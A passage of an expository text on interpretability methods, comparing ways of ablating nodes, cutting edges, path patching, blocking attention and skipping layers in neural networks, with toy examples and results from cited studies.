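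The third concerns the variation that a constant removes. Suppose a model has modules $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ and was trained with dropout, which sets random parts of a network to zero during training so that the network learns to work without them. The model normally uses $M_1$ and $M_2$, but if $M_2$ outputs zero, it uses $M_3$ instead and does almost as well. If the mean activation of $M_2$ is 0, both zero and mean ablation make the model switch to $M_3$. The score hardly changes, and the researcher concludes that $M_2$ was irrelevant. If the researcher instead replaces $M_2$'s activation with one from another input, $M_2$ still appears active, so the model does not switch to $M_3$ and performance drops. *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

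Random resampling gives each replaced node a realistic value, but it can still produce unrealistic combinations of values. For example, patching $B$ from input 3 into a run on input 1 combines $A = 1$ with $B = 1$, which never occur together in the unedited toy network. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Nearly any replacement therefore creates a combination of activations that the network would not produce by itself.

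Resampling also changes the activation more than mean ablation does. If the activation has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared change is $\sigma^2$ when it is replaced with the mean and $2\sigma^2$ when it is replaced with an independent draw. For $A$ in the toy network, these values are 1 and 2. The larger change may explain some of the extra damage from resampling.

### A defence of mean ablation

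Gao and colleagues use mean ablation to check whether small circuits are enough for a task, and they answer the objections to it. They argue that unrealistic values matter only if the circuit depends on the deleted nodes, and that even then such values should hurt performance much more often than they help. Unpredictable effects on the score would also tend to make a circuit look worse than it is. If they are right, a circuit that passes the test is unlikely to have passed because of these errors.

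Gao and colleagues respond to the objection about lost variation by also deleting the circuit itself and confirming that performance collapses. This extra test does not rule out the backup problem. Suppose a researcher sets $M_2$ to its mean, sees that the model still works, and reports $M_1$ and $M_3$ as the circuit. Deleting those two ruins performance because the model needed $M_1$ all along. The circuit passes both tests even though it includes the backup module, $M_3$, and omits $M_2$, which the model normally uses. Gao and colleagues say only that their test makes the problem less likely.

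They also acknowledge that mean ablation is an easier test than random resampling. In their early experiments, circuits did much worse when the deleted nodes were resampled, and they say their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of *Causal scrubbing*.

Gao and colleagues make a stronger argument against paired resampling. In one task, the model must decide whether to continue a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so paired resampling leaves any activation that encodes only the name unchanged. It therefore completely misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the last token. They found that good scores were much easier to get with paired replacements, but that the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

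### The case for optimal ablation

Li and Janson instead ask how well the model could have performed without the component. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the current input, while what they call spoofing inserts wrong information. A spoofed network may process the input as if it were a different one, or it may receive contradictory signals and respond in a way it never did in training.

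They give the example of a classifier with two possible inputs and total confidence in its answers, $(1, 0)$ for one and $(0, 1)$ for the other. If it depends on a single component and that component's information is removed, a sensible output is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The loss is then $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the component instead gets its activation from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite. The swap has a similar effect in the toy network, where the output on input 3 becomes 1, the correct output for input 1.

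Spoofing is hard to remove completely, but a researcher can look for the constant that causes the least damage. No other total ablation can do better on the chosen loss. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the node is set to the constant $a$. A random replacement that is independent of the input has an expected loss equal to the average of $g(a)$ over the values it might take, which can't be lower than the minimum of $g$. In the toy network, $g(1)$ and $g(3)$ are both 8, so random resampling has an expected loss of 8, while $g(7/3)$ is 4.

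In a real network there is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. For an attention head, they restrict the search to values the head could write to the residual stream.

Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small in turn on the IOI task, and measured the damage as KL divergence from the original predictions. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as random resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson consider paired resampling the best of the older methods where good pairs exist, because the replacement fits its context. Optimal ablation's ranking was the closest to that of paired resampling, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both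 mean ablation and random resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation.

Li and Janson also compared optimal ablation with noise in an experiment on factual recall. In the original method, causal tracing, researchers give the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and add strong noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens. They then restore the original activation of one component at a time and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimised constant in GPT-2 XL. The correct answer had an average probability of 30.6 per cent in the unedited model, 12.3 per cent with noise and 8.7 per cent with the constant.

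With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers at that token recovered more than 20.2 per cent. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise. The constant therefore separates the late layers from the middle layers more clearly. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because Li and Janson trained the constants to recover as much of the probability as possible, which favours high figures. That training doesn't explain the low figures for the middle layers.

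Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond what the optimal constant causes must come from spoofing, since no constant gives the network more information about the input than another. But they don't account for possible backups here. In the example with $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$, the least damaging constant switches on $M_3$, and gradient descent would tend to find it. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. However, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has backup heads for the IOI task that mainly take over when the primary heads are deleted.

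Much of the disagreement with *Causal scrubbing* comes from the different purposes of random resampling and optimal ablation. Random resampling is better for testing a claim that a component doesn't matter, because swapping the component's activations should then do no harm, and a severe test is desirable. When the aim is to measure how important a component is, damage from wrong information distorts the measurement, so optimal ablation is better.

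### How far results depend on the choice

Conclusions about whole circuits are especially sensitive to the replacement value, because testing a circuit means replacing everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported this sensitivity in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024).

Li and Janson found that the replacement method made a large difference when they compared circuits that researchers had built by hand with circuits found by automatic search. They used two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than. Greater-Than uses prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which the model should continue with a number above 12. With optimal ablation, the best automatic circuits of the same size had 29 per cent less loss than the hand-built circuit on IOI and 42 per cent less on Greater-Than. With the other methods, automatic circuits smaller than the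 hand-built ones had 84 to 85 per cent less loss on IOI and 70 to 84 per cent less on Greater-Than. The hand-built circuits thus look close to the best possible under optimal ablation but poor under the other methods. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, which is reasonable only if the hand-built circuits are roughly right.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports a starker case. The method trains a small add-on to a language model so that fewer connections are enough for a given behaviour. It cuts edges rather than whole nodes, but each cut still needs a replacement value, which comes from a paired prompt. One task is to complete a Python function's documentation with the correct one of four argument names. With paired replacements, the final circuits for Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had accuracies between 0.97 and 1.00.

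Senthil Kumar also tested circuits for this task with mean ablation:

| Model | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Accuracy under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

Random guessing among the four names would score 0.25. The add-ons were trained with paired replacements, never with averages, which might explain the failures. But circuits from the original, untrained models were similarly sensitive when they were missing a comparable share of edges. Senthil Kumar suggests that circuits become more sensitive as more edges are cut. In the table, the two circuits that failed were missing more than 97 per cent of their model's edges, and the one that still worked was missing about 94 per cent, but three circuits are too few to establish a pattern.

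The same experiments show that paired replacements are not neutral either. When Senthil Kumar cut every edge in GPT-2 small, accuracy on a grammar task with two possible answers fell to 0.17, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. On the documentation task, it fell to 0.00 in all eight models. Cutting every edge makes the network run entirely on the partner prompt, which has a different correct answer.

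### Comparing a deletion with a disturbance of equal size

When deleting a component lowers performance, the drop may have little to do with what the component computes. Some places in a network could be so sensitive that any change as large as the deletion would do as much damage. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this in image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*.

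Mean ablation of a block adds the vector $\delta = \bar z - Z(x)$ to the residual stream, where $Z(x)$ is the block's output on input $x$ and $\bar z$ is its mean output. As a control, Kousar and Zia add the same vector with its coordinates shuffled, using ten different shuffles. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The "content effect" is the accuracy after the control minus the accuracy after mean ablation. If it is positive, losing the block's output lowers accuracy more than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size does.

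Shuffling can put large values into coordinates that are normally small, which may be unusually harmful. In the first layer of one model, the shuffled control lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, while the real deletion lowered it by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore added a control that keeps each coordinate in place but gives it a random sign. This control is milder because about half of the coordinates stay the same as in the real deletion.

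Kousar and Zia mainly tested MambaVision, a family of models that combines attention with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence by updating a running state. They also tested two models that use attention without Mamba blocks. All tests used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. "Content share" in the table below compares the typical size of the content effect with the typical damage, after a correction for noise. It is 0 if the control reproduces the damage of every block, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

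| Model | Mean accuracy lost per block (percentage points) | Blocks with a significant content effect | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, the average content effect was −0.016 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.044 to +0.016, so the real deletions and the arbitrary disturbances did almost the same damage. Where the disturbance occurred mattered more, as two disturbances of about the same size relative to the residual stream lowered performance by 0.58 points at one block and 0.08 at another.

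Deletions do little damage in MambaVision-T, so its content effect can only be small in absolute terms. As a share of the damage, the effect is close to Swin-T's. The control can detect larger content effects, since real deletions in DeiT-Small did up to 4.2 points more damage than their controls. Some significant effects in the two attention-only models were reversed, with the control doing more damage than the deletion.

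Kousar and Zia also tried random resampling in MambaVision-T. It did significantly more damage than mean ablation in 7 of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none. They attribute this to the size of the change, since a resampled output differs from the original by about $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as the mean does.

A deletion that does no more damage than its control is weak evidence that the block computes something important, but it doesn't show that the block carries no information. In the toy network, mean ablation changes $A$ by +1 on input 1 and by −1 on input 3. Reversing the signs gives a control of the same size, which sets $A$ to 0 and 4 and the output to 0 and 8. The mean squared change is 5, the same as for mean ablation, even though $A$ completely determines the output.

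Kousar and Zia found the missing content in MambaVision-T when they deleted blocks in groups. Deleting all six attention blocks lowered performance by 20.6 points, while a control that applied the same shuffle to every block within a stage of the network lowered it by 7.8. For the six Mamba blocks, the drops were 3.9 and 1.8 points. These results come from image classifiers and may not carry over to language models.

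### The assumption that the replacement stands for absence

A researcher who deletes a node to learn what the network would do without it has to assume that the rest of the network responds to the replacement value as missing information, not as a signal in itself.

Zero is a plausible replacement for some nodes. A neuron like $B$ is often at 0 anyway, so later operations often receive this value in normal use. Dropout can also teach a network to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson think that zero ablation measures deletion accurately in such networks, but *Causal scrubbing* is more doubtful, because it is rarely clear how a network has learned to handle dropout. Retraining an existing network with dropout would not solve the problem, since it changes the network under study. Dropout also encourages many components to share the same work, which makes it harder to find where a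 behaviour comes from.

An attention head usually has no such off state. Its attention weights always sum to 1, so it passes something on even when nothing in the text is relevant. Li and Janson note that heads may then read from the padding token at the start of the sequence, which is the same for every prompt. In all their zero and optimal ablations, Li and Janson leave activations at this position unchanged. Zeroing these activations would remove no information about the prompt but could disrupt the heads that rely on them.

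No single replacement value is sure to represent a node's absence, so the best choice depends on the claim being tested. If random resampling leaves the output unchanged, that supports the claim that the node is irrelevant on the tested inputs, since even wrong information from it has no effect. If performance drops even with the optimal constant, the rest of the network needs information from the node that no constant can supply. If resampling lowers performance but the optimal constant doesn't, the result is ambiguous. The resampled values may have disrupted later components that don't normally need the node, or those components may normally need it and the constant may have activated a backup.

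## Cutting a connection between two nodes

Deleting a node changes what all its readers receive, so a drop in performance doesn't show which of them needed the value. An edge cut is narrower. It replaces what one node receives from another, while every other reader still gets the original value. In the toy network, where $B = \max(0, A - 2)$ and $Y = A + 2B$, let $A_B$ be the value that $B$ receives from $A$, and $A_Y$ the value that $Y$ receives. On input 3, with replacement values from input 1, the cuts give:

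| Edges cut | $A_B$ | $A_Y$ | $B$ | $Y$ | Change in $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| $A \to Y$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| $A \to B$ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |

Cutting both edges with the same value is the same as deleting $A$. This lowers the output by 4, while cutting either edge alone lowers it by 2, so half of the loss comes through each edge. The two separate losses add up to exactly 4 because $Y$ is a sum with one term per path, which is rarely true of a real network.

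### Measuring the strength of an edge

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, picture an edge as a wire between two devices. Someone who cuts the wire has to feed the open end with something. They choose random draws from the source's own distribution, because that is the only distribution a person with access to just this wire could observe. If $S$ is the set of cut edges, $P$ the original joint distribution of all the nodes and $P_S$ the distribution after the cut, the strength of the edges is the KL divergence

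$$\mathfrak{C}_S = D(P \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{P_S(v)}.$$

In the toy network, the open end of $A \to Y$ carries 1 or 3 with equal probability. On input 1, the intact network always outputs 1, but after the cut it outputs 1 or 3, so the original output is half as likely. The same happens on input 3, so the strength of the edge is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The edge $A \to B$ also has a strength of 1 bit, because cutting it leaves $B$ with its correct value only half the time.

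This measure doesn't depend on how far the output moves. If the last equation were $Y = A + 20B$, a wrong value of $B$ would cause an error in $Y$ ten times as large, but the strength of $A \to B$ would still be 1 bit. Interpretability researchers usually want to know the size of the error, so they measure the change in a task score instead.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate a cut with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most likely to ask for it. Cutting the edge from "wants the vaccine" to "becomes infected" means handing out the same number of doses at random. The strength of the edge is how much this changes the pattern of infections.

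Cutting an edge is different from leaving it out of a statistical model. Suppose $X$ is a fair coin flip, $Z$ is a copy of $X$, and the output is 1 only if the two differ. The output is always 0, so $X$ adds no information about it once we know $Z$, and a standard measure of dependence gives the edge from $X$ to the output a strength of zero. Cutting the edge makes the output 1 half the time, so the output does depend on this connection.

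### One random draw or several

If an experimenter cuts several edges at once, the open ends can receive values from one shared draw or from separate draws. In the coin example, a shared draw keeps the two inputs equal, so the output stays at 0 and the cut seems to have no effect. Janzing and colleagues therefore use an independent draw for each edge. They also point out that, in a chain $X \to Y \to Z$, a shared draw would leave $Y$ and $Z$ correlated even after every edge between them was cut.

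The toy network shows the disadvantage of independent draws. With a shared draw, cutting both of $A$'s outgoing edges gives $Y = 1$ or $Y = 5$, the two outputs of the intact network. With independent draws, half the time $B$ receives 3 while $Y$ receives 1, or the reverse. The output is then 3, which the intact network never produces on these inputs.

Independent draws do less damage than a shared draw when measured by squared error (6 against 8 on average), but more when measured by KL divergence (2 bits against 1). The reported effect of cutting several edges is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says whether the draws were independent or shared.

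### Effects along chosen paths

Statisticians had a theory of effects along particular paths before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) imagines a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. Answering this requires switching off only the path from the drug to the headache. Setting every patient's headache to zero would be the wrong experiment, because it would also remove headaches that have other causes.

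Let $x^*$ be a reference value of the cause, $x$ a new value, and $Z$ a variable that lies between the cause and the outcome $Y$. The natural direct and indirect effects are

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}], \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

The subscripts give the values that $Y$ receives, and $Z_x$ is the value $Z$ would take under $x$. In the toy network, $A$ is the cause, $B$ is the variable between $A$ and $Y$, and $A$ changes from 3 to 1. Cutting $A \to Y$ gives the direct effect, $3 - 5 = -2$, and cutting $A \to B$ gives the indirect effect, which is also $-2$.

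The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because treatment without aspirin does nothing. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the treatment cures the patient. The result also depends on the starting point. If the patient is already being treated, switching off either path prevents recovery.

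For longer paths, Pearl modifies the equations one argument at a time. Suppose $X$ feeds $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ feeds $W$ and $Y$, and $W$ feeds $Y$. To isolate the path $X \to Z \to W \to Y$, he computes

$$z = f_Z(x), \qquad w = f_W(z,\, x^*), \qquad y = f_Y(z^*,\, w),$$

where $z^* = f_Z(x^*)$. The new value travels only along the chosen path, and every other edge carries what it would have carried under the reference value.

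### Why a network allows what a clinical trial does not

To compute a natural effect for an untreated patient, we need to know how much aspirin the patient would have taken under treatment. We cannot learn this from a trial with two randomised groups, because each patient belongs to only one group. If there are no hidden common causes, we can still work out the average direct and indirect effects from data, but we cannot work out the effects along some longer paths.

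*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows that, in models without hidden common causes, a path-specific effect cannot be identified, even from every possible experiment, if and only if the graph contains a "recanting witness". A recanting witness is a node that lies on an active path from the cause to the outcome and also has a blocked path to the outcome. The node has to behave as if the cause had one value along the active path and another along the blocked path.

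Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics, which affect survival too. Suppose researchers want the effect of AZT on survival with antibiotic use held at the level it would have had without AZT. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, and the calculation needs the joint probability that the same patient would get pneumonia with AZT and without it. The corresponding question about painkillers can be answered, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers. The do-calculus, the standard set of rules for reasoning about interventions, doesn't cover nested quantities of this kind. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) extends the rules to cover them.

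The problem disappears in a neural network. Measuring the effect of $X$ along $X \to A \to B \to Y$ in the toy network requires $B$ to receive $A = 1$ and $Y$ to receive $A = 3$, which makes $A$ a recanting witness. An experimenter can run the network on both inputs, store the activations, and pass the required value of $A$ to each node. This works because the same input always produces the same activations, provided the experimenter fixes any random elements of the computation.

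### Path patching in four passes

Wang and colleagues used this freedom to trace the IOI behaviour in GPT-2 small. Their method, path patching, measures how one attention head (the sender) affects a chosen later input (the receiver). The receiver can be the final residual stream or one of the inputs to a later head. The method needs an original prompt, such as the one about Mary and John, and an altered prompt with three unrelated names. It has four passes:

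1. Run the altered prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the original prompt and store its activations.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender set to its altered value and every other head fixed at its original value. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps run as usual, and record what the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original prompt again, give the receiver the recorded value, let everything after it run normally, and measure the logit difference.

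Fixing the other heads in the third pass blocks every path that reaches the receiver through another head. The MLPs are still recomputed, so a "direct" path can pass through any number of them.

This choice changes the output in the toy network. Suppose $A$ is the sender, $Y$ is the receiver, the original input is 3 and the altered input is 1. If the third pass fixes $B$, the output is 3. If $B$ runs as usual, as an MLP would, $B$ drops to 0 and the output is 1. The second result combines two edges of the toy graph, although a researcher who treats $B$ as part of the wiring would count them as one.

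Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, averaging each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer comes first, and both numbers start from zero) greatly lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three mostly attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. In a separate test, each put the name it attended to among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

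Wang and colleagues next investigated why these heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John". A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each position it can read, then uses those weights to mix the values from those positions. Since query, key and value are separate inputs, a researcher can cut an edge into one and leave the other two intact. By patching the paths into the copying heads' queries, Wang and colleagues identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the copying heads attended more to the first "John", so the four heads seem to steer attention away from the repeated name. Deleting the four heads would have shown that they matter, but not that they act through the copying heads' queries.

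Two more rounds led to heads that detect the repetition of "John" and earlier heads that help some of them. Later researchers automated this kind of edge-by-edge search.

### Testing a whole set of paths

Path patching in this form tests one sender at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends it to hypotheses about many paths. Each hypothesis is that only a specified set of paths from input to output matters for a behaviour.

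They first rewrite the network as a treeified graph, which duplicates nodes until each copy has only one reader. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, whose outputs add to a residual stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own variable produces

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

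If all four variables equal $x$, the output is the same as before. A researcher tests the claim that the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ is unimportant by setting $x_3$ to a different input and keeping the other three equal to $x$. The toy network becomes $X_1 + 2\max(0, X_2 - 2)$, and replacing $X_1$ or $X_2$ cuts one of its two paths. The number of paths doubles with each added layer, so real experiments rely on software that reuses the results of repeated calculations.

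All the supposedly unimportant paths receive the same alternative input, whereas Janzing and colleagues draw the inputs independently. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of three components that compute the same function and a later node that averages their outputs. With a shared alternative input, the average is a value that could occur normally, which is usually not true with three different inputs. A shared input also prevents an unimportant node from looking important just because it has been split into parts. Independent draws are better for measuring the strength of connections, because cutting them should leave no dependence, but a shared draw is a fairer test of whether a group of paths matters as a whole.

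Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the method on induction, a language model's tendency to continue a repeated sequence as it continued before. For example, GPT-2 confidently predicts "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". The minimal explanation involves two attention heads. A previous-token head in an early layer marks "athan" as the token that follows "N". An induction head in a later layer attends to a token with that mark and copies it.

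They used a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs, and 100,000 texts that the model had not seen in training. Their score compares the average absolute change in loss under a hypothesis with the change when every path through the two induction heads carries the alternative input:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{change under the hypothesis}}{\text{change with no important paths}}.$$

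The minimal explanation scored only 28.2 per cent. They then added paths in three rounds:

| Hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Minimal explanation | 28.2% |
| Induction heads also read the relevant tokens through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Matching also uses a window of three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| One induction head also recognises tokens that tend to recur | 73.5% |

The last change came from looking at where the hypothesis failed. In a newspaper article about the musician Jon Batiste, the patched model did worse on repeated words such as "Bat" and "Newport". This suggested that head 1.5 copies words that often recur, even when they don't continue a repeated sequence. At one point the patched model did better than the original. "Newport Folk" had appeared earlier in the article, so the original model predicted "Folk" after a second "Newport", but the next word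 was "Jazz".

The increase from 28.2 to 73.5 per cent doesn't by itself show that the added paths are right. A hypothesis that includes every path scores 100 per cent by definition, so adding paths will usually raise the score. The evidence for the additions is stronger because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose them based on attention patterns and specific errors.

A set of paths can also score perfectly while missing part of the mechanism. If a majority vote of identical components decides a behaviour, any set of paths that includes a majority reproduces the output, whatever the remaining components do. The same redundancy can hide edges from tests that cut one edge at a time. With three identical components, cutting any one never changes the result, but cutting two can. Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing, which tests more detailed hypotheses about what each node represents.

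### Blocking one token from reading another

In a transformer, an edge can also connect two token positions. Attention knockout stops one position from reading another, for example by preventing the last token of the IOI prompt from reading "Mary". If $s_k$ is a head's score for position $k$ and $v_k$ the value it reads there, the head's output is

$$o = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}.$$

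An experimenter usually blocks position $j$ by setting $s_j$ to minus infinity before the softmax. The weight $\alpha_j$ becomes zero, and the other weights grow by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha_j)$, where $\alpha_j$ is the original weight, so that they sum to 1. The experimenter can instead set $\alpha_j$ to zero after the softmax and leave the other weights unchanged.

Suppose an attention head reads the values 10, 2 and 4 with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its output is 7. Blocking the first position after the softmax leaves an output of $0.3 \cdot 2 + 0.1 \cdot 4 = 1$. Blocking it before the softmax rescales the remaining weights to 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 2.5.

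Renormalising the weights has the same effect as replacing the blocked value with the weighted average of the others. In the example, this average is 2.5, and substituting it gives $0.6 \cdot 2.5 + 0.3 \cdot 2 + 0.1 \cdot 4 = 2.5$, the same output as renormalising. Blocking after the softmax replaces the value with zero. Choosing between the two methods is therefore another choice of replacement value.

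In the IOI task, the copying heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Blocking a weight of this size before the softmax multiplies all the other weights, including those on "John", by about 2.4. The logit difference then falls both because the head no longer copies "Mary" and because it copies "John" more strongly. Blocking after the softmax avoids the second effect, but the weights then sum to 0.41, which never happens in the intact model. An experimenter can also keep all the weights and replace only the value read from "Mary", for example with one from another prompt.

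Blocking the connection in one layer also doesn't stop information from passing directly between the two positions in another layer, or indirectly through a third position. Experimenters can block the direct connection over a range of layers, but blocking the indirect routes requires further cuts.

### Deleting a relation or blocking its message

The same ambiguity affects graph neural networks, whose input is itself a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In each layer, every node combines messages from its neighbours. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two ways of removing an edge. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the data and recalculates everything that depends on the number of neighbours. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero.

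Suppose a node averages the messages 6, 3 and 9 from three neighbours, which gives 6. Deleting the first two edges leaves only the third message, so the average rises to 9. Suppressing the first two messages by setting them to zero lowers the average to 3, because the node still divides by three. The results differ because deletion raises the weight of the remaining message from one third to 1, while suppression leaves it at one third.

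Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two edits are equivalent if adding a zero message changes nothing and no message's weight depends on which other edges exist. They checked this on small untrained networks by trying every possible set of removed edges:

| How a node combines messages | Largest difference between the two edits (logits) |
|---|---|
| Plain sum (GIN) | 0.000 |
| Sum weighted by number of neighbours (GCN) | 0.605 |
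| Sum weighted by attention (GATv2) | 0.715 |
| Mean (GraphSAGE) | 0.410 |

The attention case corresponds to attention knockout before and after the softmax.

They then tested whether the difference affects conclusions about which edges matter. For networks trained on nine graph-classification datasets, they ranked the edges with a gradient-based method, once for each kind of removal. They removed up to half of the edges in order of rank and measured how much the predicted class's score fell. In nine of the 11 combinations of a dataset with GCN or GATv2 that they analyzed, each ranking produced a larger drop under the kind of removal used to construct it. GIN served as a control, and its results under the two kinds of removal differed by less than 0.00001.

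A researcher who ranks edges with one kind of removal and tests the ranking with the other may therefore underrate the ranking. The pattern was weaker with a second ranking method, holding in only four of the 11 combinations, but that method often gave different rankings when rerun on the same graph. Only three of the combinations used attention, all on molecular data, so the size of the effect in language models is unknown.

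According to Di Mauro and colleagues, the right edit depends on the question. Structural deletion suits questions about what the network would predict if two atoms had no bond, while message suppression is more appropriate for questions about whether the network uses the message that passes along an existing bond.

### The assumption that readers can receive different values

In an intact network, all readers of a node receive the same value. Cutting an edge gives one reader a different value from the rest. A researcher who draws conclusions from the cut has to assume that the network's response to mismatched values still shows how it works when the values match. Janzing and colleagues explicitly make a related assumption, that each mechanism has a defined response even to combinations of parent values that never occur, and they note that one cannot learn this response from observational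 data. A neural network always computes a response to such combinations, but training may never have shaped it.

Cutting a single edge can mislead. Suppose $C = A$ and $Y = |A - C|$, so the intact network always outputs 0. If the input is 3 and the replacement value is 1, cutting either $A \to C$ or $A \to Y$ raises the output to 2, but cutting both leaves it at 0. Each single cut measures how $Y$ responds to a difference between $A$ and $C$ that never occurs in normal use.

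An experimenter can check for this problem by comparing the effects of single cuts with the effect of a joint cut. Here the single effects sum to 4, but the joint effect is 0. In the original toy network, the single effects of −2 and −2 sum to the joint effect of −4. A mismatch suggests the problem but doesn't prove it, because a mismatch also occurs when two paths depend on each other, as with Pearl's patient who needs both the drug and the aspirin.

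The comparison also misses some cases. In Turner and colleagues' small transformer, token position affected one feature along two paths that almost cancelled. Cutting either path alone would change the feature considerably, but the two changes would add up to roughly the joint effect, so the comparison would not detect the cancellation.

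## Skipping, swapping and rerouting layers

Cutting an edge changes the input to one downstream component but leaves every layer in place. Researchers can also rewire a network so that data skips a layer, passes through the layers in a different order, or returns to an earlier layer. Many networks still work fairly well after such edits, which can suggest that their layers are interchangeable.

### Residual networks as sums of paths

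Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tried these edits on image classifiers. They compared a VGG network, in which each layer reads only the output of the layer before it, with a residual network, in which each block $f_i$ adds to its input instead of replacing it:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1}).$$

The VGG network had 15 layers and the residual network had 54 blocks, or 110 layers. Both learned to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Veit and colleagues then deleted one layer or block at a time without retraining. Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced it to random guessing. Deleting most residual blocks made no noticeable difference, and deleting one of the few that lower the image's resolution had a modest effect.

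The difference comes from the number of paths. A two-block residual network has the same form as the two-layer network that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues split into four paths: directly to the output, through $f_1$ only, through $f_2$ only, or through $f_1$ then $f_2$. Skipping block 1 removes the two paths through $f_1$ and leaves $x + f_2(x)$. A VGG network computes $f_2(f_1(x))$, which has a single path, so any deletion breaks it. Swapping the residual blocks keeps the three shorter paths but replaces the longest with a path through $f_2$ then $f_1$, which the network never used in training.

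Let $f_1(x) = 2\max(0, x-2)$, which makes block 1 the toy network from earlier sections, and let $f_2(x) = \max(0, x-4)$. On input 3, block 1 outputs 5 and block 2 raises this to 6.

| Edit | Output formula | Output on input 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))$ | 6 | 0 |
| Skip block 1 | $x + f_2(x)$ | 3 | −3 |
| Skip block 2 | $x + f_1(x)$ | 5 | −1 |
| Swap the blocks | $x + f_2(x) + f_1(x + f_2(x))$ | 5 | −1 |
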